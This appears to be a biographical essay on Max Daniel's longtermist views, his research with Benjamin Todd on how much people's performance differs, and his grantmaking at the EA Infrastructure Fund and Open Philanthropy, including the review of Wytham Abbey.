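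*Axiological Cluelessness (2025)* challenges the exception for extinction, arguing that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good or bad on balance. On a strong version of this view, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities. Daniel could reply that health charities also have unpredictable long-run effects, but that wouldn't be a reason to expect the future to be good.

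On 27 June 2023 Vasco Grilo, a Forum user, asked Daniel whether he still believed in his two exceptions and whether he had found any other robust actions. Daniel replied the next day that he stood by acquiring resources and by "robustly positive" ways of preventing extinction, and that he knew of no other type of action that qualified. He had become more excited about some ways of acquiring resources and less excited about others, and had a richer view of the pitfalls, but he hadn't changed his mind about the strategy as a whole.

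Daniel's caveat that a particular attempt to prevent extinction can backfire also applies to acquiring resources, since people can misuse what someone acquired for good purposes. The caveat makes his claim easier to defend but less useful, because a donor who knows that some good project exists still has to find it.

### Rules and outside scrutiny

Daniel thought that the value of transformative AI depends on the incentives of the people and organisations that build and use it, as well as on what the technology can do. Policy can affect the amount and quality of safety research, and it can also change the "rules of the game". Suppose two companies would both like to spend a year testing a new model, but if only one waits, it will lose its customers to the other. Better research would give them better tests, but neither could take the time to run them without risking its customers. A law that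 makes both wait would solve that problem.

In excerpts from an email discussion, which he called tentative, Daniel distinguished the structure of decision-making from the aims of the decision-makers. Structure includes whether an AI company is a nonprofit or sells shares, and the voting rules for distributing enormous profits from AI. Some effective altruists, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, focused instead on whether the chief executive or their advisers cared about the long-term future. Daniel saw the appeal, since a few people may be easier to influence than an institution, but some of the reasons he heard for this focus struck him as "ahistoric".

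He wanted many longtermists to work directly with AI companies and other key actors. He guessed that experience of business strategy at an American tobacco company would be more useful for AI policy than academic game theory. But he worried that such ties would distort people's research and advice. He asked whether someone concerned about British rule in India in the 1800s should have joined the colonial administration. He thought that both the standard left-wing "no" and the "yes" he often heard from effective altruists to the similar question about AI were too confident.

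He worried less about sadists and profiteers, whom he thought reasonably easy to spot, than about well-meaning leaders who wrongly conclude that their good intentions and greater knowledge justify keeping as much control as possible. He admitted that leaders who reason this way might sometimes be right. Still, the worry is a serious problem for his own strategy of increasing longtermists' influence, which also depends on good intentions and on having understood AI early.

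His defence of the journalist Karen Hao fits this worry. Some effective altruists called her critical article about OpenAI in *MIT Technology Review* a hit piece. Daniel thought it was one-sided in places, but that more reporting like it would make the world better, even with similar flaws. He didn't believe that "even maximally well-intentioned and intelligent people at key institutions" were enough for a good outcome. He also wanted checks and balances, healthy competition and independent scrutiny, and the press was one of the few sources of scrutiny for nonprofits.

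He was less sure about the article itself, which he thought might crowd out better journalism or punish organisations for trying to do good. After talking to more people, he became less confident that Hao had acted in good faith from the start. Some readers with no ties to effective altruism also felt she had decided on a negative verdict in advance.

He took the same structural approach to dangerous information. Individual researchers often agonised over whether to publish a thought about AI, but he pointed out that the US government wouldn't start a project to build human-level AI because of a post on LessWrong, an online forum. He suggested starting from the outcome you fear and working backwards, asking how information reaches senior officials and what makes a story newsworthy. He expected the answers to lead to policies rather than more private worrying.

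### Faster progress or safer progress?

On 31 May 2021 Daniel published a comparison of longtermist effective altruism with progress studies, a movement to understand and speed up scientific, technological and economic progress. It began as a quick take, which he called "somewhat cartoonish". He thought the two groups were probably closer to each other than either was to any other popular worldview. Both believe that the Industrial Revolution did an enormous amount for human wellbeing and that most people underrate it.

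The two groups differ more about the future. People in progress studies worry most that science is slowing down and that growth may soon end. Longtermists agree that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe, but they worry more about engineered pandemics and AI that doesn't do what we want. Their lists of the most important past events also include the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb. They therefore favour "differential progress", which means speeding up technologies that protect us and slowing down those that endanger us. Many also expect AI to accelerate growth anyway, so they see less need to push for growth.

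According to Daniel, longtermists find the progress movement too indiscriminately optimistic. Its supporters reply that longtermists neglect growth, and that the risks longtermists worry about either aren't real or can't be reduced much except by encouraging innovation in general.

Tony Morley, who replied from the progress side, rejected the charge of blind optimism. He agreed that civilisation pays too little attention to unlikely disasters, including misaligned AI, but argued that it needs confidence and drive to deal with them. He quoted Hans Rosling's comparison of the world to a premature baby in an incubator, whose condition can be improving and still be critical. On differential progress, he said only that it was outside his expertise. This was the most important disagreement, because someone who accepts everything else Morley said must still decide whether to speed up AI.

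Daniel conceded that he might have overstated the differences, though the two groups' priorities suggested that some were real. He also found Morley's case rather focused on humans. Economic growth has made people richer, but it has also helped put vast numbers of animals in factory farms. In a separate note on poverty, Daniel accepted that human life had improved greatly over the last two centuries. He added that on many plausible views the total value of the world depends mostly on animals, and that we are largely clueless about what some of these historical trends mean for the future.

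### Had longtermists learned anything new?

On 13 August 2020, Daniel asked the Forum to name major new insights since 2015 from global priorities research or longtermist macrostrategy, the study of the large-scale questions that matter most for the long-term future. The question received 56 comments.

In a discussion of whether longtermists lacked "great people", Daniel wrote that very important ideas probably remained undiscovered. He thought so partly because effective altruists had found such ideas before and partly because we understand so little about how to make the long-term future go well. But he was highly uncertain whether longtermists should look for people who generate new ideas or put their resources into known lines of research and influence over AI.

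He suspected that AI policy in particular requires very few new insights and is mostly a matter of applying common sense and existing knowledge. He gave auction theory as a possible counterexample. He had heard that this abstract branch of economics had greatly improved how governments sell telecommunications licences, but he hadn't checked this and didn't know how many similar opportunities AI policy offers.

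He was more positive about academic research if transformative AI were 50 years away. He expected that by then hardly anyone would remember what people had said on the EA Forum or inside OpenAI's policy team, but scholars would still be reading academic papers. Universities are also better at slow progress to which many people each contribute a little.

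## How did he judge which people and projects to support?

Daniel wanted longtermists to gain influence over AI, which required choosing which people and projects to back. In a quick take on his Forum page, Max_Daniel, he disputed the view of some effective altruists that their movement mainly needed more "great people". Someone he called "very influential" in the movement had suggested this to him in conversation.

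Daniel understood the claim to be that many valuable tasks are beyond anyone in the movement for lack of talent, rather than credentials, experience or knowledge. He found this so implausible that he thought he had probably misunderstood. He suspected that most such tasks were close to impossible, or that someone in the movement could do them but the organisations hadn't found that person. Otherwise, he suspected, even a very gifted person would need training that nobody was providing.

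He also guessed that the belief came from fast-growing organisations, where everything seems urgent and managers keep saying they need someone who can do some job. That job may turn out to be writing code as well as the best engineers there without taking up any management time.

Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, replied with examples. MIRI had just hired a programmer straight out of college and could take on several more before it ran short of managers. Evan Hubinger had led the writing of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an AI safety paper, during a summer internship. Shlegeris concluded that talented people could do valuable work with little experience, and he doubted that the movement had many more undiscovered people like them.

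Daniel said he could think of about five people who might be great at one of these jobs, and perhaps five to ten more if he tried. Shlegeris answered that people like Hubinger rarely go unnoticed, because they think about problems in their own time and post the results online. But Daniel pointed out that this only reveals people who think posting is worthwhile.

They were also using different standards. By "might be great", Daniel meant that he would spend one to ten hours looking into each person, and he expected 5% to 50% of them to be suitable. On those figures, his five names would yield an average of 0.25 to 2.5 hires, so he had not identified many overlooked candidates.

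He then suggested asking instead whether it is more valuable to bring in promising newcomers or to improve the training, incentives and coordination of people already in the movement. He conceded that bringing in newcomers might be the better way to find MIRI programmers and perhaps community builders, because it is easier to excite new people than to change the minds of existing members. He still doubted that the movement literally lacked anyone with enough talent.

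### How much do people differ?

In the 2021 paper *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked for evidence on how much people's performance differs and whether those differences can be predicted. Todd had done some initial work, and Daniel was the lead author. They combined what they called a shallow literature review with theoretical arguments, and warned readers to check any specific number before relying heavily on it.

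They separated ex-post performance, which is measured after the work is done, from ex-ante performance, which is the best prediction you could have made beforehand. Lottery players who each buy one ticket win very different amounts, but their ex-ante winnings are identical. Recruiters and grantmakers need to know ex-ante performance, but most of the data are ex-post.

The review mainly compared fields by how much of the total comes from the top 1%:

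| What the researchers measured | Top 1%'s share |
|---|---|
| Value of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Citations, among scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers, among the same scientists | 4.0% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
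| Output in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

The top five rows come from heavy-tailed distributions, in which rare extreme cases can make up a large share of the total. The two rows for ordinary jobs come from normal distributions. Daniel and Todd pointed out that 4.0% and 3.7% are nearly the same, although only one of the distributions counts as heavy-tailed.

However, the two figures for ordinary jobs appear to be double what they should be. If the top 1% of cooks produced 3.7% of the output, they would average 3.7 times as much as a typical cook, but elsewhere the review estimates that even the best cook in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times the median. It also gives the standard deviation of cooks' output as 0.318 of the mean. In a normal distribution with that spread, the top 1% would produce about 1.8% of the total. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for mail carriers.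 So the gap between cooks and scientists is wider than the review suggests, though still tiny compared with the gap between scientists and start-ups.

The general point survives, and you can derive it from the log-normal distribution, a standard example of a heavy-tailed one. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. Call the standard deviation of the logarithm σ. The top 1% of people start 2.326 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. To find their share of the output, you weight each person by how much they produce, and this slides the whole curve upwards by σ standard deviations. The part that now lies above the old cut-off is the top 1%'s share:

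Φ(σ − 2.326)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If σ is zero, everyone produces the same amount and the formula gives 1%, as it should. Otherwise:

- At σ = 0.1, the top 1% hold about 1.3% of the total.
- At σ = 1, they hold about 9%.
- At σ = 2, they hold about 37%.

All three distributions are heavy-tailed, so a recruiter can't tell from that label alone whether to spend a month searching for the best candidate. σ would have to be about 3.2 to reach Y Combinator's 80%.

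A Forum reader who worked in finance made the same complaint and wanted to drop the word. Todd had said that multiplying two normally distributed traits, such as intelligence and effort, can produce heavy-tailed results. The reader simulated this with two traits distributed like IQ scores, and the top 1% got only 1.6% of the total. Daniel and Todd advised asking how heavy the tail is and choosing the population carefully, since the top 1% of billionaires and the top 1% of all citizens are very different groups.

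### Can you spot the best people in advance?

The review's best evidence comes from science. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with long careers. In their model, the citations a paper receives equal the scientist's "ability factor" multiplied by luck, which varies from paper to paper. Luck mostly determines how many citations any single paper gets, but it mostly averages out over a career, so differences in ability explain most of the variation in total citations.

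Estimates of a physicist's ability factor from their early papers predicted Nobel Prizes better than their total citations did. But for about 40% of scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, an estimate from their first 20 papers missed a standard measure of their later citation record by more than two standard deviations. The method is also slow because it counts the citations a paper has after ten years, so a prediction based on someone's first six years of work can only be made 16 years after they start.

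Daniel and Todd concluded from this that scientific achievement is heavy-tailed ex ante. That is true by their definition, but in their tables the top 1% account for only 3.1% of the ability factor. A funder who knew every physicist's ability factor would expect the top 1% to get about three times as many citations per paper as the average. The larger differences in career totals also reflect how many papers people write and how lucky they are.

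In mathematics, each extra point (out of 42) at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations later. In ordinary jobs, general mental ability predicts performance to some extent, but two meta-analyses of broadly the same data put the correlation at 0.51 and 0.22 because they corrected for flaws in the data differently.

Even a good predictor may miss whatever produces the extreme results. Suppose performance equals intelligence multiplied by luck, where intelligence follows a bell curve and luck is heavy-tailed. Smarter people will do better on average, and a few people will do extremely well. But you can't measure luck beforehand, so your prediction for each person is their intelligence multiplied by average luck, and those predictions also follow a bell curve. You would have good reason to prefer the smarter candidate, but not to expect them to be worth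 a hundred others.

This gap in the usual argument helps explain why Daniel and Todd came out of the investigation "a little less confident" that extreme differences in predicted performance are widespread. They still guessed that moderate to extreme differences are common in complex work. If success depends on the product of many factors and you can measure a good number of them, the product of those you can measure will also be heavy-tailed. They admitted this guess rested more on their general impressions of the world than on the studies they reviewed.

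### Sales, citations and luck

Several readers thought the review had measured the wrong thing. It opened with the fact that the top 1% of successful bestseller authors stay on the *New York Times* list over 25 times longer than the median author in that group. One reader replied that such authors probably aren't 25 times more talented, and that they and their marketing teams may be only slightly better than their rivals in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Daniel fully agreed and said the document had also raised other explanations, but he later accepted that he could have worded it better. Todd added that winner-takes-most markets are only one of several causes of extreme results.

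Another reader distinguished the quality of someone's output from its success, and asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for the best scientist if they get 1,000 times as many citations. A slightly worse scientist's work might be nearly as good, the reader argued, and the best scientist could build on it. Daniel answered that the right measure depends on the decision. Salaries might reward output, which people can control, but altruists ultimately care about effects on the world.

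That's a fair reply about goals, but citations are still a flawed measure. Two scientists may be racing to the same discovery, and the one who publishes a week earlier gets most of the citations. Funding the winner means the world learns the result a week sooner.

The same reader doubted that anyone can predict success well, since even venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope that a few pay off. Todd replied that most of them choose from the top 1–5% of applicants, and that after that, success is mostly luck. Daniel thought that if venture capitalists couldn't predict anything, they would save effort by picking at random. Someone else supplied better evidence from a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a fee. Many inventors go ahead despite poor ratings, so the ratings can be checked against results. Of the top-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, while none of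 the lowest-rated ones did.

Weeding out bad projects seems easier than ranking good ones, which makes picking at random more reasonable than it sounds. In 2018, Daniel reviewed the literature on funding by lottery and described the result as inconclusive. In the 2021 discussion, he explained how a lottery could beat an expert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 projects are worth 1 unit each and one strange-looking project is worth 1,000. An expert who always prefers normal-looking projects gets 1 unit per grant. A lottery gets about 11 on average, because it sometimes picks the strange one.

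The lottery does better here only because the expert is biased against the best project. An expert who picked the best project even one time in 50 would do better than chance. Daniel and Todd still listed lotteries among the questions for further research.

### The EA Infrastructure Fund

In the same year, Daniel began making such choices with other people's money. The EA Infrastructure Fund gives grants to projects that apply the principles of effective altruism or help others apply them, such as student groups, podcasts and research. He joined its new committee alongside Shlegeris, his opponent in the argument about great people. Jonas Vollmer, who ran the organisation behind the Fund, was acting chair for the first round. Daniel had taken over as chair by the time the second report came out in November 2021.

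| Period | Total | Grants | Average grant | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of 2021 | $1,221,178 | 26 | about $47,000 | not stated |
| May–August 2021 | $1,700,346 | 42 | about $40,000 | 71% |
| September–December 2021 | $2,445,941 | 68 | about $36,000 | 78.5% |

Daniel explained his first choices at length in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. He was surprised that his biggest uncertainty was how good a project had to be to deserve any money. He could imagine a reasonable strategy under which the committee made fewer than five grants instead of 26.

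One of his grants was $25,000 to Tony Morley, the progress writer who had answered his comparison of the two movements, for a children's book about how life has improved since the Industrial Revolution. Other managers worried that the benefits were unclear and would take decades to arrive, and that people might accuse the movement of trying to influence children. Daniel thought schools and newspapers rarely taught this history, and that learning about past successes might make readers more ambitious about doing good. He roughly estimated that the book would be about as cost-effective as an average activity at 80,000 Hours, but he didn't trust the number and used it only to check that the grant wasn't obviously hopeless. He thought a big success was likely enough to justify the significant chance that Morley would never finish the book.

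He also gave Pablo Stafforini $34,200 to keep building a wiki on the EA Forum. Stafforini had written 80,000 words in six months, but Daniel knew that most similar wikis had failed, and would have liked an explanation of why this one would be different. When he renewed the grant later that year, he asked Stafforini to spend a fifth of his time exploring other projects that might do more good.

He was most cautious with the Effective Institutions Project, which asked for $70,000 and got $20,417. The project aimed to work out which of the world's institutions were most worth improving. Daniel doubted that anyone knew whether making a particular institution more effective would be good on balance, such as whether the world would be safer if the US Department of Defense became better at forecasting progress in AI. This doubt reflected his worry about cluelessness. He was also wary of wrongly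 turning down a good team, so he funded a first stage that would give him work to judge. The Fund later gave the project another $25,000.

Daniel treated these small grants as a way to get information, which makes sense if you can't predict success well. This works only if someone checks the results. In the comments on the first report, he said that reviewing past grants seemed fairly important, but that he didn't know if or when it would happen because the managers had so little time.

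### Was the bar too low?

In *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) admitted that accepting 71% of applications "seems high at first glance". They reviewed their decisions again and asked Vollmer to spot-check them. He thought very few grants might have fallen below the bar. This is weak reassurance, since Vollmer had helped run the previous round and nobody yet knew how the projects would turn out.

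They also wrote that the Fund's main constraint was a shortage of excellent project ideas, of founders, or of ways to match the two. More good applications would help more than extra time judging the existing ones. This sounds closer to Shlegeris's side of his old argument with Daniel than to Daniel's, although Daniel had suspected a failure to match people with projects.

Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues attributed the even higher acceptance rate in the last four months of 2021 mostly to an unusually large share of applications from university groups, which were usually successful. In August 2022 the Fund stopped supporting most such groups. In 2023–24, under later managers, it accepted 28.3% of applications. Comparing the two rates doesn't show how much stricter the managers had become, because the mix of applicants had also changed.

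### Whose money was it?

When the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) posted its first report on the Forum, donors praised the detail but questioned the scope. A donor called weeatquince was surprised that $100,000 went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government on extreme risks, because he had expected the separate Long-Term Future Fund to pay for that kind of work. He said such surprises made him slightly less likely to donate.

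Michael Plant, another commenter, noticed that most of the committee were keen longtermists and feared that the Fund might become a second Long-Term Future Fund. He argued that if you give someone £50 for a guide dog charity, they shouldn't send it to a malaria charity, even if they think malaria matters more. Larks, a donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, added that overlapping funds take away choice, because someone who wants to support the movement but not longtermism can no longer do so.

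Michelle Hutchinson, a fellow manager, replied that helping policymakers to use the movement's principles was clearly within the Fund's purpose. Vollmer said that the Centre had happened to apply to this fund, and that many donors wanted experts to decide with few restrictions. Daniel compared the funds to newspapers, which people choose between even though they cover many of the same topics. He also thought that passing applications back and forth would have more drawbacks than it seemed, because managers of different funds often disagreed about which grants were good.

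Weeatquince later withdrew his complaint, saying he had underestimated how broad the Fund's scope was. But Plant and Larks had a point that the newspaper comparison misses, because a reader can skip a section they dislike, while a donor who dislikes some grants can't ask for that part of their money back. The Fund later appointed Peter Wildeford, partly because his expertise in global health and animal welfare complemented the other managers' more longtermist profile.

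By then small donors mattered less to the Fund's budget. It expected to give away more than $5 million in 2021, over 2.7 times as much as in 2020, but donations to the Fund for January to November had fallen from $1.7 million to $1.4 million. It turned to large funders to make up the difference and soon received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, Daniel's future employer.

### Wytham Abbey

At Open Philanthropy, Daniel evaluated a much more expensive project, Wytham Abbey. A charity in the movement had bought the manor house, near Oxford, with Open Philanthropy's money as a venue for conferences and workshops.

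He assessed the building mainly on cost-effectiveness. Once you own a building, you can't undo the purchase, but keeping it means paying the running costs and giving up what a sale would bring in. The events held there therefore have to do more good than the same money would do elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy had also raised its funding bar, the amount of good it expects for each dollar. A venue that passed the old bar could therefore fail the new one, even if its events were as good as ever. The purchase had brought the movement a lot of bad publicity, but Daniel gave public relations only limited weight in his evaluation.
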